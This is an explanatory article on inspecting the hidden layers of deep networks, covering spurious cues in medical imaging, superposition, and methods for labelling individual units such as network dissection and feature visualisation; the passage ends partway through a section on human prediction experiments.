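# Can the hidden layers of deep networks be scrutinised? Methods, limits and the search for spurious cues

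## What is a hidden layer, and why would anyone need to inspect one?

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a diagnosis or the next word, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers that the program computes from the list before it. The first list is the input, the last is the output, and every list in between is a hidden layer. "Hidden" means only that these numbers are neither the input nor the output. Anyone with a copy of the network can print them all, but it is hard to know what they stand for.

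Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a network's hidden layers compute. Researchers do this partly out of curiosity and partly because a network can give right answers for a bad reason, which testing its answers may not expose. They disagree about how far inspecting the hidden layers can improve on such tests.

### How a layer computes its numbers

Take a program that recognises handwritten digits, a standard exercise. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes one with 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image), a single hidden layer of 512 units and ten outputs, one per digit. A unit is one element of a layer, and the number it produces for a given image is its activation. (The same word also serves for the whole list of such numbers in a layer.) To get the activation of unit *j*, the program multiplies each pixel by a weight,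 adds up the products, adds a constant known as the bias, and applies a nonlinear function φ:

activation of unit *j* = φ(w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + … + w₇₈₄ⱼx₇₈₄ + bⱼ)

A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, the hidden layer would be pointless, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear. The network uses another set of weights and biases to compute ten scores from the 512 activations, then converts the scores into probabilities. It has 407,050 weights and biases in total and classifies 97.0% of unseen digits correctly.

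The training program sets those 407,050 numbers. It starts from random values, measures the error at the output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The training data specify what the last layer should produce for each image, but not what the hidden layer should produce, so the numbers it produces have no labels. They may still have meaning. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which described this way of training, reported that the hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain".

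An example with only two hidden units shows what that is like. The task has three yes/no inputs, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the right answer is *y* if *x* is true and *z* if it is false. A person could build the hidden layer by hand: ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when *x* and *y* are both true, ReLU(z − x) is 1 only when *z* is true and *x* is not, and the answer is yes if either unit is on. Training a network of the same shape, as *Feedforward Neural Networks* reports, gave this instead (the smallest weights are rounded here):

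h₁ = ReLU(2.47x + 0.00002y − 2.74z + 2.74)
h₂ = ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.23z − 3.84)
output = sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the result is correct to within about 1%. With some patience, one can see why. The output leans towards yes by default. The first unit is on in every case except "*z* and not *x*", and it pushes the output towards no. The second is large only for "*x* and *y*", and it cancels that push. The two units therefore represent both halves of the rule, though the first represents its half in inverted form. This decoding was easier because the rule was known beforehand and there are only eight possible inputs. Another training run may also give quite different weights. According to the textbook, realistic networks have too many parameters for anyone even to try.

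Most networks for medical images are convolutional, which means that each unit takes input from only a small window of the image. In an example from Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, sliding a 5 × 5 window across a 28 × 28 image gives a grid of 24 × 24 units. These units all share the same 25 weights and one bias, so the whole grid responds to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs. A layer contains several such grids. Nielsen printed the weights of twenty of them and found patches of light and dark that were clearly not random. But he wrote that, beyond this, "it's difficult to see what these feature detectors are learning".

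### Hidden layers in a transformer

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, and their hidden layers have a different arrangement. The program first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a long list of numbers. This running list is the residual stream. Each layer of a transformer holds two kinds of component, which take the residual stream as input and add their results back to it. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set this out in two steps, leaving aside some rescaling:

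h′ = h + Attention(h)
new h = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = W₂ φ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

The MLP block is thus a small network with a hidden layer of its own, usually much wider than the residual stream. A neuron, in a transformer, is one entry of that inner list φ(W₁h′ + b₁). Its row of weights in W₁ fixes what makes it respond, and its column in W₂ fixes what it adds to the residual stream when it does. (Many current models use a gated variant of the block. Some writers also use "neuron" for any unit at all, in image classifiers especially.)

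The two lists differ in how reasonable it is to interpret their numbers individually. In the MLP block, φ acts on each neuron separately, so each neuron plays a distinct part in the computation and it is at least reasonable to ask what one of them means. The residual stream has no such operation, so one could rotate its coordinate system, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same outputs from entirely different numbers. There is therefore no particular reason why any single number in the stream should mean anything.

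A direction, which is a weighted combination of the numbers in a layer treated as a single quantity, may also carry meaning. If the weights are φ₁, φ₂ and so on (a separate use of the letter), the strength of the direction for a given input is φ₁h₁ + φ₂h₂ + …, and one can measure, raise or lower it. A single unit is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether in one unit or across many. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for cases where the representation also affects what the model does. The looser sense is more convenient because it separates whether the network represents a property from whether it uses it. Features may well outnumber units, an idea known as superposition, in which case no list could give each unit a single meaning.

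### Right answers for the wrong reason

A spurious cue is something in the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Researchers also call it a shortcut or a confounder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if it happens to coincide with one age group, a network can use it to predict age. The network's arithmetic does not mark a cue as spurious, and they add that only someone who knows the subject can judge whether it is.

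They also imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To illustrate her problem with invented numbers, suppose a hospital has 1,000 knee X-rays, half of them showing arthritis, and its tag appears on 95% of the arthritic X-rays and 5% of the healthy ones.

| | With tag | Without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritis | 475 | 25 |
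| Healthy | 25 | 475 |

A classifier that uses only the tag, not the knee, and outputs "arthritis" whenever a film has one is right on 475 + 475 films, or 95%. If the hospital sells it to a clinic that tags every film, it will diagnose arthritis in every patient there. If half of those patients have the disease, its accuracy will be 50%, no better than chance.

Developers usually check a classifier with a held-out test. Before training, they set aside some films at random, say 200, and later score the finished classifier on those. This does not expose the problem here, because the 200 films come from the same hospital. About 95% of the arthritic ones and 5% of the healthy ones carry the tag, so the classifier again scores about 95%. The test measures only whether the classifier's rule holds for new films from the same source, and it does. The test would even rank this classifier above one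 that relied on the joint itself and got 90% right.

The fault shows in the 50 films that have the tag or the disease but not both, because the classifier gets all of them wrong. Anyone who sorted the films by tag would notice at once, but people sort by tag only if they already suspect the tag.

Müller and Berens (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained a network on chest X-rays chosen so that fluid around the lungs went with the patient's sex in 95% of cases. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 50%. The network scored 79% on the dataset's standard test set and 46% on X-rays chosen to reverse the correlation. A network that used only sex would have scored about 5% on the reversed set, so this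 one had presumably learned to use both the patient's sex and the fluid itself. That is probably closer to the normal case than my all-or-nothing tag example.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model on hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. It detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then built test sets in which the patients with and without fractures were increasingly similar. Matching them by age and sex made little difference (0.76). Also matching by symptoms and body mass index lowered the AUC to 0.67, and adding hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order lowered it to 0.52, which is no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues summarise this as a model that relied on the scanner type. That slightly oversimplifies the result, because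 the experiment tested the patient and hospital variables as a group and did not isolate the scanner's effect. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, still lists side markers and differences between institutions among the established causes of shortcuts.

### Three things an inspector may want to know

Two networks can reach the same answers in different ways, so it is natural to inspect their hidden layers. But the question "does the network rely on something it shouldn't?" combines three questions, and a method that answers one may be useless for the others.

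**Is the cue represented in the layer?** For the knee classifier, this means whether someone could tell from the activations alone if a film had a tag. The answer is often yes, and often for mundane reasons. In the hip study, Badgeley and colleagues could identify the scanner model from the hidden layer with an AUC of 1.00, even though the weights leading up to that layer came from a network trained on everyday photographs, a task that didn't require telling X-ray machines apart. Scanners leave visible traces in a picture, and a layer that retains a great deal about the picture will retain those too.

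A hidden layer can contain information that the network's output hardly depends on. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) trained a network to identify which part of a fetus an ultrasound image showed. The scanner could be identified from the network's last hidden layer with an AUC of 0.91, but the weights used to identify the body part were almost unrelated to those used to identify the scanner. The study then skewed the training data so that images of each body part came mostly from one scanner. The two sets of weights became more similar, most clearly in networks trained on both tasks at once, while test accuracy stayed about the same. This evidence is indirect, because similar weights do not show which task relies on the other.

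A more direct approach is to change the cue and watch the output. Adebayo and colleagues take images that lack the cue and that the model has not already put in the associated class, paste the cue onto them, and measure the share that switch to that class. They treat a model as reliant on the cue if the share exceeds 0.85 and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every cue they tried. For the knee classifier that reads the tag, the share would be 1. This test doesn't require inspecting the hidden layers, but someone has to think of testing the tag.

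**Is the list complete?** Suppose the engineer finds the tag, removes it from every film and retrains. She still wants to know whether the new model depends on the scanner, the exposure, or something she has no word for. This is the hardest of the three questions, because answering it requires assurance that no other spurious cue remains. If Badgeley and colleagues had stopped after matching by age and sex, their model would have looked sound. When they put an earlier hip-fracture model from Australia through the same kind of test, its AUC stayed at 0.99, but they had fewer variables to match, and the result is reassuring only about those. Engineers may even introduce a shortcut themselves. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* traces one to the routine step of removing the skull from brain scans before training. Inspecting the hidden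 layers does not settle the question by itself either because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an analysis can correctly identify one internal route to an answer and miss others that produce the same answer.

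## How can one feature be spread over many units?

A network need not give each feature its own unit. If it did, the engineer's list would be easy to complete, because an inspector who had labelled all 512 hidden units of the digit classifier would know that nothing was left to find. Researchers knew of good reasons for a network to spread features across units long before today's networks existed.

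### Local and distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a scheme with one unit per thing a "local representation". In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

One advantage of a distributed code is that it generalises. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training stores this fact by slightly changing the weights of all the units that are active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the new changes cancel the old ones in the units that all apes share, leaving the fact stored only in the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.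 In a local code, a change to the chimpanzee unit would not affect the gorilla unit. A distributed code can also cause unwanted changes to what the network has learned about unrelated things, which is called interference.

The other advantage of spreading a feature over many units is that fewer units are needed to record it with a given accuracy. Suppose that 100 units, each either on or off, have to record the position of a dot on a page. Each unit could cover one square of a 10 × 10 grid, but Hinton and colleagues showed that the units record the position more accurately if each covers a large circular zone that overlaps with many others. A dot then switches on many units, and the pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The number of edges along a line across the page is proportional to *nr*, where *n* is the number of units and *r* the radius of the zones, so larger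 zones give a more accurate position even though each unit alone locates the dot less precisely. For a feature with *k* dimensions, the accuracy is proportional to *nr*^(*k*−1), so with six dimensions, doubling the radius improves it 32-fold.

The scheme fails if many dots are close together, because their zones overlap and many arrangements produce the same pattern. Hinton and colleagues concluded that it works only when features are sparse, meaning few are present at a time. Sparsity is still the central condition in the modern theory.

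### Composition and superposition

In *Distributed Representations* (2023), an informal note with the same title as the 1986 chapter, Olah argued that people use "distributed" to mean two different things. He borrowed an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which on/off units have to represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours.

| Code | Units | A red square switches on | Two objects at once |
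|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | the "red square" unit | no difficulty |
| Composition | 8 | the "red" unit and the "square" unit | ambiguous: a red square with a blue circle looks like a red circle with a blue square |
| Dense superposition | 4 | its own four-digit binary pattern | the patterns run together |

In composition, several units combine to describe one thing, but each unit still has a meaning of its own, so an inspector can learn eight labels and then understand all sixteen objects. In superposition, features outnumber units, and the units may have no such labels. In the dense code, no unit means anything by itself, and most colours and shapes cannot be read from any weighted sum of the four units.

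Olah's main point is that letting features combine freely and representing many features compete for the same space. A layer of *m* on/off units has 2^*m* possible patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2^*n* patterns, so there can be no more features than units. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, the same units could represent 2^*m* features.

Most real cases probably lie in between. If at most two of 100 features are ever present together, there are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 possible combinations, and thirteen units can represent them all because they have 8,192 patterns. A code can also mix the two strategies. In one of Thorpe's examples, units A and B together mean "green" and units D and E together mean "square". Colours share units with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still be combined with any shape.

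### A small network that overlaps its features

Counting patterns shows that there is room for extra features, but not that training would find a way to use it, or that the next layer could read the result. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with a very small network. Its input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, each of which stands for the strength of one feature. The network has to squeeze them into a hidden layer *h* of only *m* numbers and then recover the original list:

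h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature *i* in the hidden layer. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of *h* with each of these directions, giving one number per feature. The constants in *b* shift these numbers, and the ReLU sets any negative results to zero. Training adjusts W and *b* to minimise the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over many random inputs.

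Elhage and colleagues varied two things. One was sparsity, the probability *S* that a feature is absent (if present, its strength is a random number between 0 and 1). The other was importance, the weight Iᵢ that the error on a feature carries. With five features of unequal importance and only two hidden units, they found:

- When all the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and ignored the other three.
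- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90%, it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon.

The results were similar for 20 features in five dimensions and 80 features in twenty. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the findings, though the Redwood group found that the levels of sparsity and importance at which features began to overlap changed a good deal with the nonlinear function. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later analysis of the same model with equally important features, also describes an intermediate outcome in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some.

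The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the error of the model behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first part falls as the network represents more features. The second rises with the overlap between them, whether the dot product is positive or negative, and in a linear model this penalty always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. With a ReLU, a negative dot product costs nothing as long as only one feature is present, because the false reading it produces is below zero and the ReLU removes it.

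### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case can be worked out by hand. Suppose two hidden units have to represent three features of a knee X-ray: a hospital tag, a bone spur and a metal screw. The best layout for three equally important features is to point them 120° apart:

tag = (1, 0)
spur = (−½, √3/2)
screw = (−½, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −½. Let *b* be zero. If a film has only a tag, the hidden layer is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct values. The output is also correct for a tag of any strength, and for a spur or a screw alone.

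If a film has both a tag and a spur, the hidden layer is their sum, (½, √3/2). The reading for the tag is 1 − ½ = ½, the reading for the spur is also ½, and the reading for the screw is −1, which becomes 0. The network detects the right two features, but at half their strength. The error is worse when the strengths are unequal. With a tag at 1 and a faint spur at 0.4, the reading for the spur is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which becomes 0, so the network misses the spur.

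Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, point out that when all three are present at full strength, the directions add up to (0, 0). A film with none of them also gives (0, 0), so no decoder can tell the two films apart. No other layout would have less total overlap. The survey gives a lower limit for *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions: the squared dot products, counting each pair twice, must add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. Here the limit is 1.5, and this layout meets it exactly, since six times ¼ is 1.5.

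Whether the overlap is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, and otherwise absent. The squared error is 0 with one feature present, ½ with two and 3 with three, so the average error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The alternative, giving the tag and the spur a unit each and always guessing *p* for the screw, has an average error of *p*(1 − *p*).

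| Chance that each feature is present | Error with three overlapping directions | Error with two separate ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Overlap increases the error for common features, leaves it unchanged for features that appear on one in three films, and reduces it by a factor of about 65 for features that appear on 1% of films.

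Tighter packing also produces positive overlaps, which the ReLU does not remove. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so if two neighbours are both present, each gets a reading of 1.31 (an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026)). If only one is present, its neighbours get a false reading of 0.31. Elhage and colleagues found that their network learned a slightly negative *b*, which cuts off small readings. It also learned longer directions to make up for the loss. But a negative *b* also weakens or deletes genuine but faint features.

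### How many directions fit into a layer?

A layer of *m* units has room for only *m* directions at exact right angles, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number can grow exponentially with *m*. To see why, suppose each of a direction's *m* coordinates is set to 1/√*m* or −1/√*m* by a coin toss. The dot product of two such directions is an average of *m* random signs, which mostly cancel out, so its typical size is only 1/√*m*, or about 0.016 in a layer of 4,096 units.

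Large overlaps are rare, since by a standard inequality the chance that a dot product lies outside ±ε is at most 2e^(−*m*ε²/2). *N* directions form about *N*²/2 pairs, so some set of coin tosses avoids every such overlap if *N* is below e^(*m*ε²/4). For 4,096 units and a tolerance of 0.1, this gives about 28,000 directions. For 8,192 units it gives about 780 million, because doubling the width squares the number.

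Shi and colleagues stress that these figures are a poor guide to how many features a layer can use, because a network also has to read several features at once and their small overlaps add up. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features of strength 1 typically disturb each reading by about 0.16, and 1,000 disturb it by about 0.5. If a fixed linear readout must work for every combination of *k* active features, the width a layer needs grows almost as fast as *k*², but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A slower method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs a width roughly proportional to *k*. In the toy model, each feature is present with a fixed probability, so adding features also increases the number present at once. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the model's capacity therefore grows only in proportion to its width,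 though the proportion can be large if features are very sparse.

### Why the individual units may still matter

The toy network's hidden layer has no nonlinear function, so nothing makes its features line up with its units. The same is true of a transformer's residual stream. MLP blocks and convolutional layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which sets the neurons' axes apart from other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis.

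To test how the frequency of features affects this, researchers added a ReLU to the network's hidden layer and trained it on ten features with five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron served a single feature. When they were present 4% of the time or less, a pair of neurons represented each feature, and each neuron served several features. At frequencies in between, the same network contained both kinds of neuron. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cats and cars, is called polysemantic.

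In another experiment, a network had to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers using 40 neurons. The obvious method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two neurons per number, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 numbers. When the numbers were nonzero at least 30% of the time, each neuron again worked on one number. As nonzero values became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic. At 0.1%, all of them were, and the network still computed useful approximations. Superposition can therefore involve computation as well as storage.

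A privileged basis therefore makes features more likely to align with individual neurons, while sparsity makes this less likely. The experiments suggest that common and important features are the most likely to have dedicated neurons.

### Features that need more than one direction

Every feature so far has been a single direction whose strength is one number, but some properties need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for multidimensional features that do not split into simpler ones. By their definition, the latitude and longitude of a place would not count if the two vary independently, because one could treat them as two separate features. Mutually exclusive labels, such as breeds of dog, would not count either.

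Researchers searched the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then grouped similar directions together. The days of the week lay on a circle, in order. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so someone who measured only the first coordinate could not tell Tuesday from Sunday. The months of the year also formed a circle.

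A circle in the activations may be a by-product that the model doesn't use, so Engels and colleagues also intervened on it. They gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B completed 29. They then moved the point for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that word's activations to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations did. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so having the representation doesn't guarantee that a model can do the task.

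Engels and colleagues propose a revised superposition hypothesis, in which a layer's activations are a sum of many sparse features that may each occupy a line, a plane or a slightly larger space, with little overlap between these spaces. The mathematics of overlap still applies, but a list of single directions would break up a feature like the weekday into pieces that mean little separately. It is unclear how common these multi-dimensional features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and they could not tell whether others are rare or their method missed them.

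Researchers can also easily read too much into a shape. The weekday circle seems to consist of seven separate states, and the arcs that researchers drew between them have no clear meaning in the model. Earlier evidence from Mistral 7B had suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because the phrase "very early on Monday" shifted Monday's point towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the points by at most 6.3°, compared with at least 44° between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them by similar amounts. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the activation along the circle hardly affected the predicted hour, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one or two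 hours.

### What superposition would mean for an inspector

If a layer uses superposition, going through its units one by one will not produce a list of its features. The inspector first has to find the directions that represent features, and she can't tell from the number of units how many there are. Elhage and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to ruling out unknown problems, because the features have to be separated before one can check them all.

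It would also make repairs less precise. In the knee example, suppose the engineer deletes the spurious tag by removing the hidden layer's component in the direction (1, 0). A film with only a bone spur then changes from (−½, √3/2) to (0, √3/2), and the reading for the spur, a genuine sign of disease, falls from 1 to ¾.

A linear probe, which predicts a feature from a weighted sum of the activations, may miss a feature that is present. Shi and colleagues consider two rare features that share one unit, one as a positive number and the other as a negative one. A ReLU can separate them almost perfectly, but a linear probe never explains more than half of the variation in either, however rare they are. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that the network does not represent a cue.

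In the toy model, rare and unimportant features overlapped first. If real networks behave the same way, a tag that appears on half of all films may well have its own direction, while a cue that appears on one film in a thousand would be much harder to isolate.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but they used a tiny network trained to do little more than reproduce features that they had chosen and made sparse and mostly independent. They write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their best evidence about larger models is that the theory fits earlier observations. For instance, later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 have more polysemantic neurons, and the features there are presumably rarer. Language models also store information about people whose names occur less than once in a million tokens, and there are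 probably more such people than neurons.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and others (2024) in which neurons came to represent several features by chance, because of their random starting weights, in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and research from 2026 has challenged the belief that single neurons are as unreadable as superposition implies. To confirm superposition in a given layer, one would have to show that the layer holds more recoverable features than it has units, but nobody has the true list of a real network's features to check against.

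## What does inspecting one unit at a time show?

Units are already separate, so an inspector who wants to list a layer's features can start by finding out what each unit responds to and labelling it. Researchers who studied image classifiers this way in the 2010s reported finding units for table lamps, bicycle wheels and people. By 2024, many researchers had come to distrust such labels.

### Strongest examples and synthetic images

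The simplest method is to run the network on a large set of images that it did not see in training, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the nine or ten with the highest. If they all contain dogs, the unit gets the label "dog". (In a convolutional network, researchers usually count a whole grid of units with shared weights as one unit.)

The photographs may also have grass in common, and then it is unclear whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. Feature visualisation tries to avoid this problem by building an image from scratch. The program starts with random noise, calculates how the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and adjusts all the pixels a little in whichever direction raises it:

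new image = image + η × (gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels)

Here η is a small step size. The program repeats this many times while the network's weights stay fixed. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) explain in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that plain gradient climbing can produce patterns that excite the unit but have no recognisable form, so programs also jitter and rotate the image during the process.

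Synthesising an input by gradient ascent can overstate what a unit needs. In the three-input network that learned the rule "*y* if *x*, otherwise *z*", the second hidden unit, ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.23z − 3.84), in effect detects "*x* and *y*". But gradient ascent would also switch on *z*, because that raises the activation from 3.79 to 4.02, and the synthetic input would suggest that the unit needs all three.

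Some units also produce pictures that are hard to label. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a hidden unit for which the procedure kept producing the same mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub. The best-known case is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they saw no trait that these had in common. At the time it was the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, and superposition was a possible explanation for it, though later research has reinterpreted the neuron.

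### Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the inspector's eye with a score. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect images in which people have marked the areas that show each concept. Their collection covered 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.
2. Run the network on all of them and find the threshold that unit *k* exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
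3. In each image *x*, mark the region M where the unit exceeds its threshold.
4. Compare M with the region L that people labelled as concept *c*, and add up the results over the images:

   IoU(k, c) = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest score, as long as the score is above 0.04.

IoU stands for "intersection over union", the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit's marked regions and the regions labelled "lamp" each contain 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, since 77/1,923 is just over 0.04. But scores for large things are bound to be low. A unit that marks 1,000 pixels, all inside 10,000 pixels of sky, scores only 0.1.

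Human raters checked the labels for AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a description that raters agreed with. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because the collection had too few words for simple colours and textures. The method cannot find a concept that is missing from the collection, so a unit that responded to a hospital's tag would at best get a label like "white". It also gives each unit only one label, even though some units matched more than one thing, such as one that responded to both jets and white ellipsoids.

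Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a similar procedure to VGG-16, a larger network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and several concepts matched more than one unit. One unit detected airplanes, although the training labels included "airfield" and "runway" but not "airplane". Its IoU was only 9%, but a threshold on its activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in a different set of photographs with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

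They also tested whether the network used these units by switching some of them off. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top twenty, it fell to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed. This was good evidence that some labels described something real, but it applied only to units the method could label. The 93 distinct labels found for the layer's 512 units are far from a complete list of what the layer responds to.

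### Are units better than random directions?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already questioned whether units deserve special attention. In AlexNet and a network that recognises handwritten digits, they picked the images that activated each unit most. They then drew a random direction, which gives every unit in the layer a random weight, and picked the images with the highest weighted sum. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit. For example, the digits that most activated one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those with the highest weighted sum for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning is in the layer's activations as a whole rather than in separate units.

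However, they judged the resemblance by eye and reported no scores. In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues tested the same idea by randomly rotating a layer's coordinate system. As with a transformer's residual stream, the outputs stay the same if the next step reverses the rotation. Each unit of the rotated layer is a random direction in the original layer. If random directions were as meaningful as units, the rotated layer should match about as many concepts as the original, but it matched 80% fewer.

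In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) suggest why the two studies disagree. Some directions in the rotated layer had top images that looked consistent, such as a set of heads, but their overlap with the concept was lower when measured over the whole dataset. Inspecting a handful of top images, as Szegedy and colleagues did, is therefore a lenient test. The result also fits the idea that convolutional layers have a privileged basis, though it shows only that units are better directions to read than random ones, not that they are the best.

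### Meanings that change with the dataset

Top examples were even less reliable in a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a model from 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels were about people taking things like business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and bags. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit the other two.

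To see how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top examples or a random sample. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80%), 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 random samples (14%). The annotators were therefore not just imagining the patterns, but the patterns changed from one collection to another, and the average neuron had 2.5 different ones.

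Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be close together, and so to resemble one another, whatever the direction represents. Some meanings held across collections. In any single collection, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections, though this was well above chance.

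The "neurons" in this study were the 768 numbers in the model's output for a sentence, not neurons inside an MLP block. There is less reason to expect such numbers to have individual meanings, so the finding that they did no better than random directions doesn't contradict the rotation test on AlexNet. The warning about datasets applies more widely. In the knee example, where 95% of arthritic films carry the hospital's tag, the films that most strongly activate a tag-detecting unit would mostly show arthritic knees. The engineer could easily label the unit "arthritis" unless she also looked at films from elsewhere.

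### What people can predict from the images

If the images explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new ones. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on 767 units from nine image classifiers. Participants saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Random guesses would be right half the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

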